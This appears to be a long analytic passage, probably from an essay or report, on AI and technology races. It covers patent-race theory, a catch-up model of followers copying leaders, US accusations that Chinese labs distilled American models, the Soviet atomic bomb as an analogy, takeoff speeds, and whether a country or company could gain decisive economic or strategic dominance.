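In both cases the winner is the firm whose victory gives the two firms the larger combined profit. With fierce competition, the firms together earn 8 if A wins and 4 if B does. With gentle competition, they earn 9 if A wins and 11 if B does. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, asked whether the same principle applies when firms choose their effort continuously. They found that the gap between the firms tends to move in the direction that raises combined profits, although other effects, including the cost of effort, can work against this.

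If the race never ends and being ahead brings a benefit at every moment, the leader works both to keep its rival from catching up and to get so far ahead that the rival stops trying. Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, found that competition in an endless race need not be fiercest when the firms are close. The result that rivals compete hardest when they are close therefore depends partly on the race having a finish line or, in a tug-of-war, a lead large enough to end it.

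Growth economists have built related models of industries that innovate step by step, in which a follower must reach the leader's level before it can overtake. Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2001) used such a model in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* to study how market competition affects the pace of progress. Suppose a firm one step ahead earns 10, a follower earns nothing, and level firms earn 4 each when competition is gentle and 1 each when it is fierce. A level firm that takes the lead then gains 6 in a gentle market and 9 in a fierce one, while a follower that draws level gains 4 in a gentle market and only 1 in a fierce one. Fierce competition therefore makes level firms work harder but discourages followers.

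Leads shrink in the simpler version in *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005), which assumes that if a leader advances again, its follower automatically copies the leader's previous technology. The gap can therefore never exceed one step. The leader gains nothing from further research and does none, so the only possible change is for the follower to catch up.

### Laboratory and industry tests

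There is less evidence on these predictions than theory. IPdigIT (2014), a site on intellectual property, reports that some scholars call patent-race models "highly stylized and counterfactual", but adds that it is hard to judge whether the models are counterfactual when so few people have tested them. Outsiders cannot easily observe a firm's research effort or its position in an unfinished race.

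In a laboratory race, the experimenter sets the distance to the finish and records every investment. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) had participants run the multi-stage race modelled by Harris and Vickers. The discouragement the model predicts largely did not appear. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the race did not come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widened.

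Level competitors invested more near the end, as the theory predicts. But Zizzo found that participants generally invested more as they made progress, whatever their position, so this result may reflect that habit rather than a response to the rival. Firms in the model have no reason to behave this way. In the three-step race above, for example, a firm well ahead should relax just before it wins.

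A newer experiment fits the theory better. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) paired participants randomly and anonymously and showed them the full state of the race. They varied the starting positions and the distance to the target. Average effort was highest among players who were level, lower among leaders and lowest among followers. Players who started behind were also less likely to win.

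That is the ordering Grossman and Shapiro derived, but the two experiments differ. Kassab and Xie's race has no fixed number of rounds, and knowledge can spill over from one player to the other, after which the recipient tended to invest more. Assigning the head starts helps separate the effect of being ahead from differences between players. When everybody starts level, people who like to invest heavily tend to become leaders, so comparing leaders with followers partly compares two kinds of people.

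The prediction that leaders work harder than followers has held up less well in industry. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) examined computer disk drive makers, whose racing behaviour is comparatively easy to identify. Firms that trailed the leader innovated more. Lerner connects this with Reinganum's work on established firms, which have less to gain from a new product when it replaces one they already sell.

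A follower might also innovate more often because its next improvement is easier once another firm has shown that it can work. Lerner controls for technological opportunity, financing constraints and the turnover of firms. The pattern was weaker where firms made drives for their own use or where many firms were entering, and in both situations a firm has less reason to respond to any one rival. Lerner therefore has a stronger case for strategic behaviour than a count of innovations alone would provide.

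Leaders in the same industry were sometimes less vulnerable. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* tests a model of successive product generations on disk drive data from 1977 to 1997. The results support the model's prediction that leaders keep their position within a mature generation. Small firms bring their own innovations to market when they pioneer a new generation, but license them to others in a mature one. A firm could therefore be safe in an established product and still lose its position when the next generation arrived.

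The step-by-step models have some support from a wider range of industries. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues compared the patents of British firms with the strength of competition in their industries. Innovation rose with competition up to a point, then fell as competition grew stronger. The rise was steeper in industries where firms were technologically close, as one would expect if competition spurs evenly matched rivals to innovate. The evidence covers whole industries, so it does not show how one firm responds when another pulls ahead.

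Winning a race may itself lead to more research. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, developed a way to identify races in patent data and found that they are common, particularly in information technology. To isolate the effect of winning, they compared narrow winners with narrow losers, who should be similar in other respects. The winners did more follow-on innovation, and it was closer to the subject of the original patent. This fits the idea that an early success can strengthen a lead. However, a patent also gives its owner a legal right to build on the invention, which an ordinary technical lead does not.

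Evidence from drug companies suggests that firms do not always react strongly to what their rivals do. *Racing to Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) used the internal records of ten large pharmaceutical firms to study individual research programmes. It found that the investments of competing firms were only weakly correlated, even though a patented drug can be worth a great deal to whichever firm gets there first. Differences in the firms' own abilities, new scientific opportunities and the cost of changing a programme's size explained investment better than racing did. A laboratory cannot quickly hire many experienced chemists when a rival reports progress, and it may not want to dismiss the ones it has when it falls behind.

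## How followers learn from the leader

The followers in the models so far had to make nearly all their progress themselves. Real followers also learn from the project in front. They read its papers, hire its staff, study its products and sometimes steal from it. Economists call this flow of knowledge *diffusion*. Diffusion lets a weak follower keep pace with a strong leader, but it may help less as the follower gets close.

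### The catch-up equation

If the follower progresses at speed a through its own research, and copying closes a share d of the remaining gap G each month, its total speed is a + dG.

Gan uses this rule to work out how long the follower needs to draw level with a leader that has halted. As the follower advances, the gap narrows and there is less left to copy. Each unit of progress lowers the follower's speed by d, so the speed decays exponentially at rate d, starting from a + dG. The follower draws level when nothing is left to copy and its speed has fallen to a. This happens after T months, where (a + dG)e^(−dT) = a, and therefore

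T = ln(1 + dG/a)/d

The earlier example, in which a follower 6 units behind copied about 0.8 units a month and added 0.2 of its own, corresponds to a = 0.203 and d = 0.133. The formula then gives a catch-up time of 12 months, compared with a raw lead of six months.

| Months since the leader halted | Gap | Progress per month from copying | Progress per month from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
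| 3 | 3.5 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The follower covers more than two thirds of the distance in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

The ratio of the catch-up time to the raw lead depends only on how much the follower copies. Let u = dG/a, the follower's copied progress divided by its own. The raw lead is G/(a + dG), and dividing T by it gives

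(1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

Catching up takes 1.4 times the raw lead if the follower copies half of its progress, twice the lead if it copies four fifths (as in the example), and 4.7 times the lead if it copies 99 percent.

Copying also keeps the gap from growing without limit while the leader is still moving. In the drifting-gap model, a follower with a fifth of the leader's speed would fall steadily further behind. With copying, a wider gap gives the follower more to copy, so the gap settles at the size where the two projects move equally fast. If the leader's speed is 1, that size is (1 − a)/d, or 6 units in the example. Two projects can therefore keep a steady gap even if one is better at research.

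### How much of the follower's progress is copied

The 6-month and 12-month figures in this example come from the AI Futures Project's judgments about China. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from copying. Gan infers the share by working out how much copying would make both judgments true.

The estimated share of its progress that the follower copies depends heavily on the raw lead, which the group put at 4 to 8 months. If catching up takes 12 months, the share is 94 percent for a raw lead of four months, 80 percent for six months and 58 percent for eight months. In Gan's main model, where research speeds up as computing power grows and AI improves, the share is 81 percent and copying closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month.

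The inference is also partly circular, because the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year was already based on the belief that China copies a great deal.

### Slowing the follower down

A leader, or its government, can try to slow the follower's own research, for instance by restricting sales of advanced chips. It can also try to reduce copying through better security. With the leader halted 6 units ahead, the catch-up time in the example changes as follows:

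| Size of the cut | Cut to own research (a) | Cut to copying (d) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 12 months |
| 10% | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| 50% | 16.4 | 16.3 |
| 90% | 27.8 | 24.9 |
| 100% | Never catches up | 29.6 |

Small cuts to the follower's own research or to its copying have almost the same effect here, but only because the catch-up time is twice the raw lead. Gan shows that a small percentage cut in research adds that percentage of the raw lead to the catch-up time, while the same cut in copying adds that percentage of the rest of the catch-up time. If the raw lead is four months, a 10 percent cut in copying adds about 0.8 months and a 10 percent cut in research adds 0.4. With a raw lead of eight months, the figures swap. The AI Futures Project's range for the American lead therefore does not settle whether chips or secrets matter more.

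The table assumes that the leader halts as soon as the cut takes effect. If the leader keeps moving, a cut in copying has more time to work because the gap grows. Halving d eventually doubles the gap to 12 units and the catch-up time to 24 months, though half of the change in the gap takes about ten months. Halving a widens the gap to only 6.8 units and lengthens the catch-up time to about 17 months.

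In Gan's main model the gains are smaller, because the follower's own research accelerates while it catches up. Halving the rate of copying lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, and cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months.

### Publication, open weights and staff

Much of the knowledge that spreads between AI projects is shared voluntarily. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of its reasoning model R1, along with a paper on how it had trained the model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or build on it. American and Chinese companies were equally free to learn from R1.

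In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected the short-term effects of such sharing to be mostly good, but he worried about the time when advanced AI arrives. If rivals have shared their code and their science, they may be so close together by then that no project can win while using a safety method that slows it down or reduces performance. He thought openness about safety methods and goals, however, was plausibly good in both the short and the long run.

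The catch-up equation gives a rough estimate of the effect that concerned him. If openness doubled d in the example, the gap would settle at 3 units instead of 6, and the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to 6. This calculation leaves out what the leader learns from others, which would help it stay ahead.

Bostrom's distinction is hard to apply when the same research improves both safety and capability. The AI Futures Project proposes that US companies publish the results of a required amount of safety research. They would also publish the code by default, except for code that would reveal a model's architecture. The project concedes that companies might then keep their best methods out of the safety experiments to avoid leaking them, which would make the experiments less useful.

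Knowledge also spreads when staff change employers. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired a group of researchers from OpenAI to staff a new laboratory. That August, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files about its Grok models before a planned move to OpenAI. Researchers who change employers legally still remember which ideas failed, and that can save a follower months of experiments. Such knowledge leaves little trace, so its contribution to d is especially hard to estimate.

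### Training on a rival's outputs

The most disputed channel is *distillation*. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the stronger model shows its reasoning, the weaker one can learn from the steps as well as the results. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms of use.

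OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distilling their models in early 2026, and the White House followed with a memo in April, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a more detailed notice, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies have extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They allegedly used a grey market of intermediaries to get around regional blocks, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

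The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and claim that it makes development significantly faster and cheaper. If they are right, d is large. But a count of tokens does not measure how many months of research they replaced, and the agencies' summary gives no figure for this.

Some of the details are also hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025. DeepSeek later updated both models, which may explain some of the entries, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after the period the agencies give.

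China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation is a common practice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* objected that the notice contained no evidence. The ministry's defence of distillation as normal does not rule out that Chinese companies did it.

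Moonshot declined to comment on the notice, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI did not immediately reply to reporters. Several leading Chinese laboratories, however, deny that distillation explains their progress, as Tom's Hardware notes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. OpenAI renewed the distillation charge against Moonshot at the end of September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

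American laboratories can try to detect distillation from how accounts behave. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs such as round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, and groups of accounts that act together. The agencies behind the warning recommend that laboratories share such information, since a campaign spread over several providers may look harmless to each of them. They also suggest giving suspected copiers less useful answers, for example by limiting the depth of reasoning or switching them to a weaker model without notice. Laboratories that do this will sometimes give honest customers worse service.

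Anthropic described stronger defences of its own in October, according to Tom's Hardware, and developers now also obscure their models' reasoning. DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble with these obstacles. Tom's Hardware estimates that the leading Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, compared with an earlier estimate of three to six months for open-weight models. This is hard to use as evidence about d, because the US government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, which would also slow the followers' own research.

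A laboratory can also withhold its best model from the public. Suppose the leader's public model is 2 units behind its internal one and the follower can copy only the public model. If the follower in the example starts 6 units behind the internal model, it would need about 10 months to match the public model and another 10 to cover the last 2 units on its own. The leader would give up the revenue that the better model could have earned.

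### The Soviet atomic bomb

The best-known case of catching up by espionage is the Soviet atomic bomb. The United States tested the first plutonium bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, sooner than most American officials had expected.

The Soviet project had several sources inside the American one. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, who handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The US government also made a good deal public in the Smyth Report, an official account of the project's general methods that it released days after the bombing of Hiroshima. The Soviet Union quickly had the report translated.

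The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this intelligence, which means the intelligence saved roughly two or three years. A US congressional committee estimated in 1951 that the spies saved the Soviet project at least 18 months. Both figures are estimates of what would have happened without espionage, but both imply that it sped up the project and was not necessary for its success.

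One reason espionage did not save more time is that a bomb requires more than a design. The Soviet Union had very little uranium in 1945. It had to find and mine more, build reactors, and extract the plutonium. Its first production reactor started only in 1948, about three years after Soviet physicists got the American design. The physicists also had to check what the spies sent, since an error or a deliberate deception could have ruined the test.

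Soviet scientists had meanwhile worked on their own design, which they tested in 1951. It was lighter and considerably more powerful than the copy. The Soviet leadership had chosen to test the American design first because it was known to work. Copying therefore saved time and also reduced the risk of failure, a benefit that the catch-up equation leaves out.

Stolen model weights would be more immediately useful than a stolen bomb design, because a thief with enough chips could run the model at once. The AI Futures Project considers US companies far from secure against a hostile state, and warns that China could obtain superhuman AI right after an American company builds it. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco found the former Google engineer Linwei Ding guilty of economic espionage for stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Those files would have helped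 a rival build computing infrastructure, but would not have given it the weights of a finished model.

### Does copying stop when the follower draws level?

The equation assumes that the rate of copying is proportional to the gap, so it falls to zero when the follower catches up. Without this assumption, the leader has much less extra time. If the follower in the example could keep copying 0.8 units a month until it caught up, it would reach the halted leader in 6 months instead of 12.

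Distillation could plausibly work like this for a while. A halted leader's model still answers questions, and a follower that has learned a tenth of what it can from the model may learn the next tenth just as quickly. Copying might also be very fast from the start. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June 2026 and Kimi K3 was out in July, so if the claim is true, the delay was a matter of weeks.

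Theft of weights fits the equation least well, because it closes most of the gap in one step. If, for illustration, thieves had a 5 percent chance of success each month, a leader that counted on a 12-month catch-up time would have a 46 percent chance of losing its weights within the year. Any appreciable risk of theft makes a single number for the catch-up time misleading.

Copying one rival probably cannot by itself put a follower ahead. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in September 2026 that China could never get ahead because it distils American models. That conclusion holds only for a follower that does nothing but copy. In Gan's model, the follower also does its own research, and it passes any leader that stops for long enough.

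Copying alone could put a follower ahead if it has several rivals to copy. The agencies claim that Chinese companies try to take the best capabilities from each American model. A company that learned coding from one and mathematics from another might end up with a better all-round model than either. Two rivals that are level overall can also learn from each other if they have different strengths. Beijing claimed in July that American developers had trained their models on Chinese examples, which would mean that each side copies the other.

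A follower can also look closer to the leader than it is. In September, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their users' requests on to Claude, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. A company that did this would be selling the leader's abilities without having acquired them, and could no longer offer them once the leader cut off its access.

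### Can a follower copy without the leader's computing power?

In Gan's model, copying requires no computing power. The follower's own research produces only what 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would, but the follower keeps pace at the start because copying provides the rest. A follower with even fewer chips would close the same share of the gap each month by copying.

DeepSeek's experiments with R1 support part of this. The company trained one copy of a mid-sized open model from Alibaba with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and another copy on answers written by R1. On a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students, the first copy solved 47 percent of the problems and the second solved 73 percent. Learning from a stronger model thus worked better than an expensive form of independent training. DeepSeek cautioned that going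 beyond the current frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

But a follower needs computing power to use what it copies. It has to train its own model on the collected answers and then run that model for its customers. Methods for training a very large model are of little use to a company that lacks the computing power to train one. A shortage of chips may limit AI followers as a shortage of uranium limited the Soviet project. Zhipu AI, also known as Z.AI, has reportedly delayed releases because it lost access to advanced chips. Chinese chips are a poor substitute so far. According to figures from Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin performs about 25 times as many low-precision calculations per second as a forthcoming Huawei chip.

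If copying does depend on computing power, restricting chips slows both of the follower's sources of progress. In the example, halving only the follower's own research lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 16, but halving both its research and its copying lengthens it to 24.

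## Whether leads grow when AI speeds up research

A project can speed up its research by having AI do some of the work. A developer with better AI could then improve it faster than its rivals improve theirs, so a small lead might keep growing. Whether it does depends on how much of the progress the rivals share, and on whether one measures the lead in months or in capability.

### Identical projects that share nothing

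Suppose two projects have the same resources, learn nothing from each other, and start six months apart. The follower goes through the same stages as the leader, so it reaches every level of capability six months later, even if research becomes a hundred times faster along the way. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, compares such projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first.

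The ratio of the two projects' capabilities depends on how progress affects further progress. A simple family of growth laws is

dA/dt = gA^(1+b)

where A is capability, g sets the pace, and b sets how the growth rate responds to A. If b is zero, capability grows by a constant percentage. If b is positive, the percentage rises as the AI improves, and if b is negative, it falls.

When b is zero, capability grows exponentially at rate g, and the leader stays ahead by a factor of exp(gL), where L is the lag. If capability doubles every six months, a project with a six-month lead is always twice as capable as its follower.

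For other values of b, multiplying both sides of the equation by −bA^(−1−b) gives

d(A^(−b))/dt = −bg

so A^(−b) changes at a constant rate. If b is positive, A^(−b) falls steadily and hits zero on a definite date, when A would be infinite. With t months left before that date, A^(−b) equals bgt. The follower has t + L months left, so the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is

((t + L)/t)^(1/b)

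For a lag of six months, the ratios are:

| Months the leader has left | Ratio if b = 1 | Ratio if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 7 | 49 |

The ratios are larger for b = 0.5 because, at the same distance from the end, growth is twice as fast.

If b is negative, the ratio shrinks towards 1. With b = −1, capability grows by the same amount every month. A leader that has worked for 12 months is then twice as capable as a follower that has worked for six, but after ten years it is only 5 percent ahead.

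Real capability cannot become infinite, because chips can perform only so many calculations per second, even perfect software can do no more than use them all, and new chips take time and energy to make. Growth must eventually slow, which in this equation means b becomes negative. The follower then reaches the same limits six months after the leader, and the ratio returns to 1. Accelerating growth can therefore give the leader an enormous advantage, but if the projects are identical and isolated, the leader has only about six months to use it.

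### Whether software progress can accelerate

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked whether AI could keep accelerating its own improvement without more chips. The answer depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research doubles.

One can translate r into the growth law above. Let R be the total research done so far, so that A = R^r. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the pace of research is proportional to A, because more efficient software gets more work out of the same chips. It follows that dA/dt is proportional to A^(2−1/r), which means that

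b = 1 − 1/r

Growth accelerates if r is greater than 1. If r is 2, then b is 0.5, as in the last column of the table. If r is 0.5, then b is −1, and even fully automated research produces only steady gains. Estimates of r from past software progress are rough. They come from a period when people did the research and the supply of chips was growing, so it is hard to separate the effect of research from that of computing power.

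Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate about a 60 percent chance that such a feedback loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates are judgements about uncertain inputs. If ten years of progress happened in one year at an even pace, a six-month lag would equal five years of progress at the old speed.

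Experiments may limit this process. Suppose researchers spend half their time thinking and writing code, and half waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the first half ten times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast thinking and coding could at most double the pace. To go beyond that, AI would have to choose better experiments or learn the same things from smaller ones. More efficient software also lets a project run more experiments on the same chips, but some questions about large models may be answerable only with large experiments.

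No public evidence up to late 2026 shows that AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress for a sustained period. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of this, since writing code is only part of the work. Researchers' impressions are also unreliable. In a 2025 experiment by the research group METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the experiment is weak evidence of their present effect, but it is still a reason to distrust self-reported gains.

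Faster progress in AI capabilities would not by itself show that AI is speeding up research, because developers have also been spending more on chips and staff. Measuring AI's contribution would require knowing how fast the same company would have progressed with the same budget and weaker tools.

### The length of a lead and the length of a takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a machine much more intelligent than people would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological superiority great enough to allow complete world domination. His answer depends on how the project's lead, in time, over its nearest rival compares with the length of the takeoff, the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence.

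Bostrom looked at past races for strategically important technologies to see how far the second project tends to lag behind the first. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States. The United States launched its first satellite in 1958, about four months after the Soviet Union's first, and sent its first astronaut into space in 1961, less than a month after Yuri Gagarin's flight. If lags between AI projects also range from weeks to a few years, a takeoff that lasts days would probably be over before the second project's had begun. If takeoffs last decades, several projects would be going through one at the same time.

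Suppose the second project's takeoff begins at random, on average a year after the first one's. The leader then has roughly a 98 percent chance of finishing before the second project begins if a takeoff lasts a week, 61 percent if it lasts six months, and 5 percent if it lasts three years.

*Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, explains that he classes AI takeoffs as slow if they take decades or centuries, moderate if they take months or years, and fast if they can be over in minutes. An older forecast by Tom Davidson, which the blog Astral Codex Ten discusses in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), falls in the moderate range. He expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs to being able to do all of them, and to become clearly superhuman within another year.

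The historical cases are weak evidence for what would happen in that range. People remember these races because two rivals were close, so they may understate the usual lag. They also show only when each country reached a single milestone, whereas two AI projects could be six months apart on one skill and two years apart on another.

### Do leads shrink as everything speeds up?

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if several projects went through a takeoff at the same time. He imagined AI progress as an industrial revolution running 10 to 100 times faster than the first. He reasoned that a 30-year lead in technology was plausibly enough to dominate the world during and after the industrial revolution, though not for most of history before it. If the required lead shrinks as progress speeds up, 0.3 to 3 years might be enough during an AI takeoff.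 Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and Kokotajlo thought a project could keep one by keeping its discoveries secret.

In his 2021 review, he explained that he had confused leads in ideas with leads in time. Suppose two projects each gain 100 ideas a year, 90 of them from public research that both can use. A leader with 300 secret ideas is three years ahead. If all research speeds up tenfold, the same 300 ideas give it a lead only a tenth as long, just as six months became 18 days in the earlier example. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas, but its rival also learns most of what it learns.

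The identical cars stayed three seconds apart because all their acceleration came from their own engines. In Kokotajlo's corrected version, 90 percent of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

But a shrinking lead does not necessarily put the leader further from dominance. If the lead required for dominance also shrinks tenfold, as Kokotajlo's original argument assumed, a project that had a tenth of the lead it needed still has a tenth. The leader therefore gains from faster research only to the extent that its progress is private. Kokotajlo thought that a single company responsible for 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have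 enough for dominance.

If a developer sells its best AI model, its rivals can also use it to speed up their research. If the developer keeps the model to itself, only its own research benefits.

Kokotajlo and Davidson returned to the question in the 2025 LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* This time they disagreed about whether copying would speed up along with research. Kokotajlo argued that spying, leaks and reverse engineering happen at a human pace, so if AI made the leading country's research 100 times as fast, foreign engineers would still need months to take apart a new product, which would be obsolete by then. Davidson replied that if both sides have good AI, copying a design with clues should speed up at least as much as inventing it without any.

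In the catch-up equation, the effect of faster research on a lead depends on whether copying speeds up too. In the earlier example, copying closed about 13 percent of the gap each month, and a follower with a fifth of the leader's own research speed stayed six months behind. Suppose both projects' own research becomes 100 times as fast. If copying does not speed up, the gap eventually grows from 6 units to 600, and the lag falls at first but then returns to six months. If copying also becomes 100 times as fast, the gap stays at 6 units and the lag falls to about two days.

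The two partly resolved the disagreement when they noticed they were imagining different followers. Davidson was thinking of countries with AI of their own or access to the leader's, and Kokotajlo of countries whose AI was months behind during a very fast takeoff. In *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, a project six months behind does not yet have AI as good as the best human researchers when the leader's algorithmic progress is at 100 times the normal speed. Davidson accepted that a six-month lead in such a scenario might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who are also much smarter and think four times as fast. He agreed that copying could then be too slow, at least until software progress ran out and the followers' AI became about as good as the leader's.

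If the leader's factories take many years to multiply, followers with equally good AI have time to catch up in industry. If the factories take only months, the leader may already control most of the world's useful machinery.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) describes how a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth. Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which increases its output further. Davidson therefore expects growth to accelerate, though he notes that most economists do not.

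His illustration uses the growth law with b = 1 and two countries that do not trade or copy each other, one with twice the output of the other. If the larger country's output would become infinite after 30 years under the formula, the smaller country's would after 60. The larger country produces 3 times as much as the smaller after 15 years and 11 times as much after 27. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, the ratio would stay at 2.

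Trade changes the result, because countries that trade grow like one large economy. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output, so the countries producing the other 75 percent could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks that a lead in AI could raise the American share above half, and points out that Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. A 25 percent share cannot grow eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would reach 73 percent, close to Davidson's figure of about 70.

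Davidson finds the objection about copying the most convincing. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. Foreign factories would so build many of the new machines, and foreign engineers could study them. The US government could forbid such sales, but it would have to give up a lot of income and act against its own companies. Davidson considers this most likely if the United States and its allies, who already produce more than half of world output, set out together to outgrow authoritarian countries. He also considers the possibility that a small group seizes power in the leading country.

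A single company could coordinate such a plan more easily than a country, but it would start with far less. In Davidson's example, a company with a monopoly on advanced AI acquires machinery worth $1 trillion, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. The company would overtake the rest of the world after doubling its machinery nine times. If it had nine months before a rival caught up in AI, it would have to double its machinery every month, but Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AI could do all human work. He later raised his estimate of the company's chances because its AI might improve a lot before this part of the race began, but he would still bet against the company.

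A much larger economy also does not automatically let a country dominate others. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out in the LessWrong discussion that the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea, yet the United States cannot dictate to either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson conceded that he had overlooked this, but answered that such a large economic lead would also bring a technological lead, which might eventually let the leader disable its rivals' weapons.

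### RAND's simulations

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models when an economic lead sustains itself. The model tracks the gaps between two blocs in the quality of their AI, how widely their economies use it, and the hardware available to run it. A bloc that uses AI more widely learns more about how to improve it, and better AI spreads more widely. The extra income pays for more hardware. Copying, saturated markets and the follower's own investment tend to narrow the gaps.

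Leaving hardware aside, if x is the gap in quality and z the gap in use, both measured as logarithms of the ratio between the blocs, they change at the rates

dx/dt = λₓx + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z

where β is the strength of learning from use and ρ is the effect of quality on use. The two λs say how fast each gap would grow or shrink by itself. If both gaps would shrink by themselves, the lead still grows when βρ is greater than λₓλ_z.

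Suppose each gap would otherwise shrink by 20 percent a year. If β and ρ are both 0.1, two equal gaps each lose 20 percent a year and gain back 10 percent, so the follower catches up. If β and ρ are both 0.3, each gap grows by 10 percent a year. A lead can therefore sustain itself even when better AI does not directly speed up AI research.

A shortage of hardware limits how widely the leader can use its AI, which at first helps the follower. But if the leader spends enough of its extra income on data centres, the shortage eventually protects its lead, because the poorer follower cannot afford to match that spending.

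Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader began each run with a temporary advantage lasting 3 to 24 months. The blocs converged in about a fifth of the runs because the model's feedback was weak enough. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer initial advantage hardly changed how many runs diverged, but it made the gaps larger. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs that reached a 100-fold gap rose from 46 percent with a three-month advantage to 62 percent with a 24-month one.

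These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew λₓ evenly between −0.3 and 0.5, which made it positive in about five eighths of the runs. When λₓ is positive, the technology gap reinforces itself and divergence is certain in this model. The upper limit of 0.5 relies on Eth and Davidson's suggestion that automation could make software progress three to six times as fast. Sytsma took a factor of four and assumed that half of software progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the speedup stays with the leader. The last two figures are guesses, and halving either would halve the limit.

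Of the simulation runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96 percent had a self-reinforcing technology gap. Based on how often Sytsma's ranges produce a self-reinforcing gap, roughly three quarters of the runs with one reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the runs without one. Wider use of AI and investment in hardware can keep a lead growing, but they rarely produced overwhelming dominance within 20 years in these simulations.

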